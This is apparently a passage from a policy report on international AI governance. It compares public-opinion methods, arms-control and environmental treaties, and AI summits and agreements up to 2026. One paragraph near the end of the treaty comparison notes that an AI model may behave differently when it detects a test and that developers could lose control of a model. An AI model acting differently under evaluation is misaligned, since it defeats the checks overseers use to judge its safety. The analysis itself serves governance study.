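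This fits what governments asked for before the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva. In their submissions, they ranked help with skills and computing power first. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting, where recurring themes included closing the gap in access to AI and protecting human rights and children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

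The widest formal agreement among governments is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. They included China but not the United States, which was not a member at the time. The text centres on human rights and dignity, and calls for human oversight of AI, which had no heading of its own in the 2019 comparison. It also states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments that watch their citizens closely still accepted it, but this committed them to little, because the Recommendation is not binding and does not provide for inspections. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence of what governments would give up, though it is good evidence of the language they will accept.

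### Asking people about AI itself

People's general values may not predict what they think about a technology they have only recently encountered. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes a more direct approach, in which the organisation asks thousands of people in more than 70 countries about AI and publishes their answers for anyone to use. It wants the results to influence how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. In *Democracy and AI*, it warns that "private defaults become global rules" without such alternatives.

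Open data let other researchers check the results, but small national samples limit what they can learn about a single country. If 7,000 people from 70 countries took part, there would be an average of 100 per country. Even with random sampling, a result of 50% from 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Such data are more useful for comparing large regions than for showing a negotiator what people in Kenya or Peru want.

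The wording of a poll on an AI treaty can decide its result. Many people might support "an international treaty to prevent dangerous AI" but object to foreign inspectors or to waiting longer for new medicines. A pollster can test this by describing these drawbacks to a randomly chosen half of the sample. The difference in support between the two halves shows how much the result depends on whether the drawbacks are mentioned.

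The same method could show which game the public thinks its country is playing. Pollsters in the United States and China could ask people whether their country should hold back if the other does, and whether it should if the other races. People who answer yes to the first question and no to the second see a trust dilemma, while people who answer no to both want their country to race whatever the other does. A third question, about what they expect the other country to do, would give a rough public estimate of the probability *p*.

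Few people have a settled opinion about limits on AI training runs, so a poll records whatever comes to mind. Deliberation gives them time to form a view. Organisers typically invite a random sample of the public and send everyone a briefing that both supporters and opponents have checked. Participants question experts who disagree and discuss the issue in small groups. They answer the same questions before and after, and organisers also survey a comparison group that did not take part to see whether opinion was changing anyway.

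Polls are better for predicting how voters would react if their government announced a treaty tomorrow, while deliberation is better for finding out what they might accept once they understood it. But people who have spent a weekend studying AI are no longer typical of the public, and whoever writes the briefing can steer them. Confident speakers may also dominate the discussion. An online project in which people answer questions without having to deal with one another's arguments is closer to a poll, even if thousands take part.

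### Choosing by the average or by the least supportive group

After people answer a survey, someone has to decide what counts as the shared view. Suppose researchers ask people in three regions about two proposals (the figures are invented).

| Proposal | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| B | 72% | 70% | 68% | 70% | 68% |

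Proposal A has higher average support than B, but most people in Region 3 do not support it. More than two-thirds of people in every region support B. B is therefore the better candidate for shared ground, which depends on a proposal's support in the least supportive region. This measure suits a treaty better than the average does, because a state can refuse to sign, and strong support in Region 1 does not bring in Region 3.

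The average depends on how much weight each region gets, and the table weights them equally. If researchers weighted regions by population instead, and Region 3 held half the population while the others held a quarter each, average support would be 64% for A and 70% for B. If the other two regions are equal in size, B has the higher average whenever Region 3 holds more than about 37% of the population. Reporting only a global average therefore involves a political choice about whether people or regions count equally.

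Choosing by the least supportive group gives a small group great power to block a proposal, and the result depends on how researchers draw the groups. Region 3 might contain a minority that strongly opposes B, but the results would show this only if researchers counted that minority separately. The method also favours vague proposals. A third option that consisted only of the statement that AI should benefit humanity might get 95% support everywhere and beat both A and B, although it would settle nothing.

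Chance can also make countries seem to differ more than they do. Suppose 70% of people in each of 70 countries support a proposal, and researchers survey 100 people in each. The lowest of the 70 results would typically be near 59% by chance alone. Researchers should survey more people in that country before treating it as the main obstacle.

### How measurements mislead

Abstract wording is the most common way to make parties appear to agree when they don't. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) finds that the AI strategies of all six Gulf states it studied mention privacy, and five mention accountability. These mentions don't show whether a citizen could stop an official from reading her messages. Researchers can find out by describing a case in which privacy conflicts with something the government wants and comparing the answers. Negotiators can test a treaty's wording in the same way.

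Translation can change a question's meaning without anyone noticing. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. An English speaker who reads a question about "AI safety" may think of accidents, while a Chinese speaker thinks of threats to the nation. To catch such differences, pollsters can have a second translator translate the question back into the original language, and ask a few respondents to explain it in their own words. For the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only participants who had relied on the pictures and not opened the written descriptions, and the same three clusters appeared. This check wouldn't work for questions about "human control", because a picture can't replace the term.

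The people who design such measurements also come from few places. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that AI testing methods from a handful of countries can miss how AI performs elsewhere. Surveys have a similar limitation, since their writers can only ask about the values they have thought of.

Online surveys miss people who are offline, who tend to be older, poorer and more rural. Comparing the sample with a census reveals the gap, which researchers often correct by weighting. If people over 65 make up 5% of the sample but 20% of the population, researchers give each of their responses a weight of four. This assumes that older people who use the internet think like those who never do, which only in-person interviews can test.

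Where governments punish dissent, respondents may give the answer they consider safe. A list experiment can reduce this problem. Half the sample receives three harmless statements, and the other half receives the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "Our government takes too many risks with AI." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the average is 1.4 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, many people are probably holding back. The method needs large samples and may not reassure every respondent, but without some such check, high reported support for a government's AI policy is weak evidence of what people think in a country with heavy censorship.

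Governments do not always speak for their people. Some write strategies with little public consultation, and diplomats may sign a text to please an ally or avoid embarrassment. Negotiators can compare these documents with independent public surveys. If the public supports a limit that the government opposes, the value may be widely shared, but an agreement will still be hard to reach. If only the government supports the limit, the next government may withdraw from the agreement.

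### Where values converge and where priorities split

Protecting human life has the best support as a shared value. Two of the strongest worldwide preferences in the Moral Machine reflect it, and most AI guidelines include avoiding harm. The evidence for reciprocity is also good, although it comes mainly from dealings within societies. A rule under which each side gives up the same dangerous act to prevent deaths on both sides draws on both values.

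Many governments support human control of AI in their public statements. UNESCO's members endorsed human oversight, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have not agreed on what human control requires for other decisions, and the large studies of public values did not test whether people support it.

Of the three beliefs behind a narrow agreement, researchers have the least evidence that people and governments share a duty to report honestly to rivals. Curry and colleagues did not test truth-telling, and the transparency that guidelines praise mostly concerns what developers disclose about their AI systems, not what governments tell their rivals. Negotiators would therefore be taking a risk if they assumed that everyone accepts this duty.

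People and governments disagree when a rule has to rank people or divide benefits. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment disagreed about how much youth and status should count in deciding whose lives a self-driving car should spare. Researchers have trouble agreeing on how to define fairness. Many governments want access to AI before they want limits on it, and they differ over whether data should stay within national borders or move freely. An agreement that tried to settle these questions at the start would take on the disputes where there is least agreement, whereas a ban on a few catastrophic acts could avoid most of them.

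Even a value that everyone holds may not lead rivals to cooperate. Loyalty to one's own group is among the most widespread values in the ethnographic record, and it can drive a race to build AGI as easily as it can support an agreement. Two governments may both believe in keeping promises and still expect each other to cheat. Surveys can help them find terms their people would accept, but each government will judge the other's reliability mainly by its actions.

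## Lessons from agreements on nuclear, chemical, biological and other technologies

Rival governments have had to judge before whether they could rely on each other to limit weapons and industries that none of them wanted to give up alone. Five questions help compare their agreements: what interest the parties shared, what each could see from outside, who could check compliance, what a party could gain by cheating, and what happened when one party suspected another. The answers help to show how much trust each agreement needed.

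### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. His speech, reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), explained that this would simplify inspection, because if only the authority could lawfully carry out these activities, finding anyone else doing so would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Baruch warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

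Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted states to ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons at once, and to consider enforcement only after the ban took effect.

Baruch's and Gromyko's proposals each required the other side to take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have withdrawn with valuable intelligence. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.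 Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

A fairer sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb the year before, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials valued the US nuclear monopoly as a source of diplomatic power. If both governments preferred having the bomb to a world without it, they were not in a trust dilemma, and more trust would not have helped.

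Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. One was that the Soviet leadership would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to its existence. The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no practical effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

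### Inspecting nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects on a smaller scale than Baruch had proposed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they received help with nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Most governments shared an interest in not having more nuclear-armed neighbours.

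A satellite can find a large reactor but cannot show what its operators do with the fuel. States therefore declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors measure it. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. It aims to detect a diversion of that much highly enriched uranium within one month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

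*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspections have worked. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a weapon's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities, which the original system was not designed to find. Iraq came close to a bomb, and governments responded in the 1990s by drafting the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. Baker found no major failure under the protocol, but few states have tested it. The IAEA also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

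Inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew. Inspections had accurately shown that Iran was complying, but they could not keep the United States in the deal.

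North Korea took another way out. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The dispute then blocked agreement at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the third in a row to fail. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks. The treaty remains in force, and inspectors still work in most member states. But any government considering whether to declare its AI data centres to inspectors now has to take into account that declaring a site makes it easier to bomb.

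### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some agreements impose much lighter obligations on the parties. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that makes a state's intentions easier to judge without restricting what it may possess. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It opened that August as a pair of teleprinter links, which operators tested every hour.

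Neither side could gain much by cheating on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, because neither had to believe the other's messages. The hotline was useful during the Middle East war of June 1967, when American and Soviet leaders used it to explain what their forces were doing. But it could not ensure that they told the truth. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and he publicly called the Soviet leader's explanation false.

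The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other. They had been shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Captains could see any breach and their navies could respond in kind, so neither side had much to gain by cheating. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints privately.

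These meetings continued through the worst tensions of the early 1980s, and in 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less common than before the agreement. But in February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about where foreign warships could sail. The navies could manage accidents and bad manners, but they had no authority to settle a dispute over territory.

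### Counting missiles

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. Baker reports that the Soviet government had rejected inspectors as spies. It accepted them fifteen years later in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban made cheating easier to recognise because a single missile would prove it. Anyone developing new missiles would also have to test them where the other side could watch. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile plant in each country.

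Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Europe. By then neither side had the right to inspect the disputed equipment, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew in August 2019. It also withdrew because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned type.

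New START, in force from 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Satellite pictures show missiles and bombers, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors therefore chose a missile at short notice, the hosts covered its warheads to protect their design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year, under rules so detailed that they allowed each team "two rolls of adhesive tape".

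These checks worked, but political hostility ended them. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them. According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear threats, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its own data and shut out Russian inspectors. Russia promised to respect the warhead limit, but nobody could confirm that it did. The United States later suspected that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024.

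New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but he apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States wants China included in any new limits. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that in October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders.

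Modest agreements have lasted longer than ambitious ones. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that the United States and Russia now have no arms limits and no talks on new ones, for the first time since the 1970s, but that a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war still applies. A government can keep such an agreement even with a country it detests, because the agreement does not require it to reduce its arsenal.

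### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory from the outside. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, secretly built a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and under the Biological Weapons Convention they could do little more than ask questions or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1989 onwards, and Russia's president admitted the cause of the outbreak in 1992.

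The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating. Without inspectors, an honest party could not convincingly show that it was honest. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, governments failed to agree on inspections. The United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues report that it was concerned about companies' proprietary information.

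The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and a member can request a surprise "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory. By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

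Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with than declared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 the members suspended its right to vote. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. A few months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would have been embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might have faced a similar demand in return.

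The difference between the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions is good evidence that inspectors matter, but it does not isolate their effect, because germs are also harder to check than chemicals. A laboratory can destroy an incriminating culture in minutes and grow another from a tiny sample, while a useful chemical arsenal fills warehouses.

### The ozone layer and CERN

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline up to 1996. They could move this fast because a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on any chemical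 the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, used trade restrictions and funding to bring in reluctant countries. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the treaty risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. A fund set up in 1990 paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

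Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and consumption, and no inspectors visit their factories, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government closed down illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Members have usually treated failure to comply as a problem to solve. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its phase-out deadline, it received money to close its factories and had to accept restrictions on its exports. Members could be this lenient because cheating brought some money but no power over anyone else.

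Twelve countries, including France and West Germany, founded CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none could easily afford alone. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Members promised to work together but accepted no limits on their own weapons programmes, so Britain and France could belong to CERN while building nuclear arsenals. Former enemies learned to work together there, but they were already partners in other ways. CERN ended its co-operation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. The results of particle physics are also easy to share because they bring little immediate power, whereas the partners in a joint AGI project would have to decide who controlled the finished system.

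### Whether trust or checks came first

| Case | Shared interest | Visible from outside | Who could check | Gain from cheating | Response to suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (rejected) | Avoiding atomic war | Very little | A proposed world authority | A decisive weapon | Punishment without a veto, as proposed |
| NPT and IAEA | Fewer nuclear-armed states | Large sites, but not their purpose | International inspectors | A bomb | Reports, sanctions, in some cases attack |
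| Hotline | No war by misunderstanding | Whether the other side replied | Operators at both ends | Little | Disbelieving the message |
| Incidents at Sea | No accidental clashes | Ships' behaviour | Both navies | Little | Private yearly meetings |
| INF Treaty | Removing fast-striking missiles | Missile tests | Each other's inspectors until 2001 | Some military advantage | Five years of dispute, then withdrawal |
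| New START | Predictable arsenals | Missiles and bombers, but not warhead numbers | Each other's inspectors | Some military advantage | Joint commission, then suspension |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No germ warfare | Almost nothing | Nobody | A secret weapon | Denials until defectors spoke |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical warfare | Large plants, and use in war | International inspectors | A weapon of terror | Investigation, loss of voting rights |
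| Montreal Protocol | An intact ozone layer | Gases in the air | Scientists anywhere | Money | Aid and trade limits |

The lasting security agreements often followed a scare, and none followed a period of warm relations. The hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, the naval agreement after years of near-collisions, and the stronger nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Governments then started with checks they could easily accept. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more to them.

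The INF Treaty partly supports the view that trust should come before verification. Soviet leaders refused inspectors in 1972 and accepted them in 1987, and missile-counting technology had not changed enough to explain the difference. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power wanting a less hostile relationship, so a political opening came before the inspections. But he still did not ask the Americans to rely on his word. The Biological Weapons Convention relied most on good faith, and it also saw the worst cheating.

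The end of New START shows that an agreement with inspections still depends on both governments wanting it. Inspections can make it unnecessary to believe in a rival's honesty, but once one government decided that other disputes mattered more, it could shut the inspectors out without building any extra missiles.

These cases also make verification look more effective than it is, because governments seldom sign limits that they think they cannot verify. In 1978 and 1979 the superpowers discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite in orbit, while the Americans worried that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. They reached no agreement, and a review of signed treaties alone would miss such failures. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a single large shock could have changed the outcome of a case like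 the Baruch Plan, so its dilemmas are a better guide than its result.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The R Street Institute used the Soviet biological programme to argue against binding limits on AI. The example supports that conclusion if AI is as hard to inspect as biology was in the 1970s, but Baker thinks it need not be. He studied rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. He estimated that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections. However, the preparation is demanding and includes developing a secure way to check chips without exposing what they are working on, which he did not claim anybody had finished.

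AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect almost every lesson. One difference is that anyone who has a piece of software can copy it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched missiles being destroyed. The same method would prove little for AI, because a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives.

Tracking scarce physical inputs carries over better to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that after Hiroshima, much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that had to be kept from the Soviet Union. Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public and that a bomb also took expertise, money and industry. IAEA inspectors accordingly count uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips could play a similar role in AI, since few companies make them and frontier training needs a great many. However, running a trained model takes far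 less compute than training it, and a state that had stolen one would not need to repeat the training. Counting chips could therefore support a limit on training but would do much less to contain an existing model.

Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, so the chemical and ozone agreements are closer models. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments held trial inspections at industrial plants, and companies helped to shape the rules that protected their trade secrets. Under the ozone agreement, makers of CFCs knew that their competitors faced the same limits, and a ban on trade with non-members stopped outsiders from taking over their markets. An AI agreement should likewise bind competing firms at the same time and involve them before the text is final. But the leading AI developers would have more reason to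 resist a cap on frontier AI, because it would restrict their main product, whereas few chemical companies depended on sales of nerve gas.

Most uses of AI are civilian, which is a strong argument against trying to ban military AI as a category. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which would learn a good deal about both kinds of use. States can tolerate nuclear inspections partly because nuclear technology has a few specialised uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's conventional weapons or its banks. AI is spreading through the whole economy and most of the armed forces, so inspectors could learn far more than the agreement required.

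A rule could avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting an act whatever its purpose, as Baruch's authority would have done. For example, it could prohibit unregistered training runs above an agreed size. The naval agreement suggests another way, which is to regulate conduct but not possession. A rule against AI intrusions into hospital computer systems would not require anyone to inspect a model, but the victims would discover a breach only after it had done some damage.

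Treaties have adapted to changing technology, but mostly over years. The Montreal Protocol's members took three years to replace their first target and two more to bring the deadline forward. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, an AI limit set on the Protocol's timetable would be out of date before it took effect. The Protocol's members can tighten limits without a new ratification. That power is worth copying, but the members of an AI agreement would have to use it more often and probably let technical experts make small changes between meetings.

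The IAEA's one-month goal offers a better way to decide how often to inspect. It reflects how long a state would need to turn diverted uranium into a weapon. Inspectors of AI would likewise have to work out how long a forbidden training run takes to produce something dangerous, and visit at shorter intervals than that. If better algorithms halved the time, the interval between visits would have to halve too.

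The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that the danger may come from the AI system itself. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, which a warhead cannot do. Nuclear inspectors need to establish only that a state has kept to its limits. An AI developer could obey every limit on training and still lose control of the model, so verifying compliance would not establish that the model is safe. This danger can give countries a reason not to cheat. A country that cheated on the INF Treaty put its enemies at risk, but one that secretly built an uncontrollable AI would also endanger itself.

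The best precedents for handling accidents are agreements that did not limit weapons. American and Soviet officers could discuss near-collisions every year because reporting one did not mean admitting that their country had broken an arms treaty. Soviet officials could not be as open about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, because an honest account would have exposed the whole banned weapons programme. An AI agreement would need to keep accident reports separate from accusations of cheating, because punishing every reported failure as a violation would give governments the same reason to lie.

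## What multilateral AI agreements have achieved so far

Since 2019, governments have agreed on principles for AI, held summits, signed a treaty and founded new international bodies. None of these arrangements limits what a frontier developer may build, but some have changed what governments and companies do. Companies now answer a common questionnaire about their safety work, and government laboratories in several countries have run the same tests on the same models. These actions are better grounds for trust than a signed declaration, because a government that doesn't intend to hold back can easily sign one.

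### The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They call for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. Fifty countries now adhere to them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a record of a discussion in New Delhi. China is not one of those countries, but in June 2019 it joined the other G20 members in adopting principles drawn from the OECD's.

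Adhering to the OECD AI Principles creates no legal duty, but the Principles have influenced how laws define AI. The European Union's AI Act and a later Council of Europe treaty both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words. Lawyers in many countries therefore have a similar definition to work from when deciding whether something is an AI system, though it does not help them decide whether that system is an AGI.

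In 2023 the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire, based on the code, about how they assess risks, protect their models from theft and deal with incidents. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had reported.

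The questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies, and a company that describes its precautions in public may find it awkward to drop them. But participation is voluntary, companies face no penalty if they stop reporting, and nobody inspects their records to check their answers.

Tanner and colleagues report that officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as guests. The leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but none of their published texts mentioned the Hiroshima Process. That omission gives companies that report partly to please these governments slightly less reason to continue.

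Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the New Delhi meeting that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit AI systems. He considered incident reporting one of the most important things for governments to build. The OECD can collect incident reports but cannot make a company pause.

### The four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
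| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participating government refused |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI state refused |

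The Bletchley Declaration warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments at Bletchley also promised to support a scientific report on the subject, which has since appeared in two full editions.

A promise to test models took longer to fulfil. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments would help to test new models before and after release. China did not join this part. The British and American institutes published their first joint tests of an unreleased model a year later. That model came from Anthropic, and tests of one from OpenAI followed. The American institute reached agreements with those two companies in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

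Governments still need companies' consent for early access to their models. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The order doesn't specify what officials should evaluate, and it reduces the standards agency that houses the American institute to a consultative role. Three years after Bletchley, some companies routinely let some governments test models before release, but rival governments have no right to see the results.

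Governments did not keep their main promise from the Seoul summit. Ministers there agreed to develop thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. In practice, this left the task to the companies that had pledged in Seoul to set their own thresholds. Without agreed thresholds, governments that want to stop dangerous models have no common way of recognising them.

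The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not properly address national security. Strengthening the statement to meet Britain's concerns would have made it less acceptable to the United States.

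The United States signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, and the leader of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. China had signed the Paris statement, which required nothing difficult of it. Neither signature gives a rival much reason to expect restraint. The number of signatories has tripled since Bletchley, but the statements now focus less on the catastrophic risks that first brought the governments together. The next summit will be in Switzerland in 2027.

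### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first AI treaty intended to be legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists the EU, Britain and the United States among the signatories. Signing does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty, which takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it had too few ratifications to enter into force. The Council's treaty office publishes the current count.

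The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require parties to ensure that public bodies using AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties would have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge serious violations, and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights. For private companies, a government could either apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures". This choice made it easier for countries with different laws to sign, but a company could face quite different duties in two member countries.

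The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore not cover a secret military project to build AGI or much of what a company does before releasing a model.

Bayer proposed leaving human rights out of an AI treaty so that rival states could agree on security. The Council of Europe's negotiators did nearly the opposite. Their convention shows that dozens of governments can agree on binding rules for AI, but it leaves out the subjects on which the United States and China most distrust each other. Parties to the convention would report to a conference of the other parties on how they were applying it, but no international inspectors would visit to verify the reports.

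### Testing the same models together

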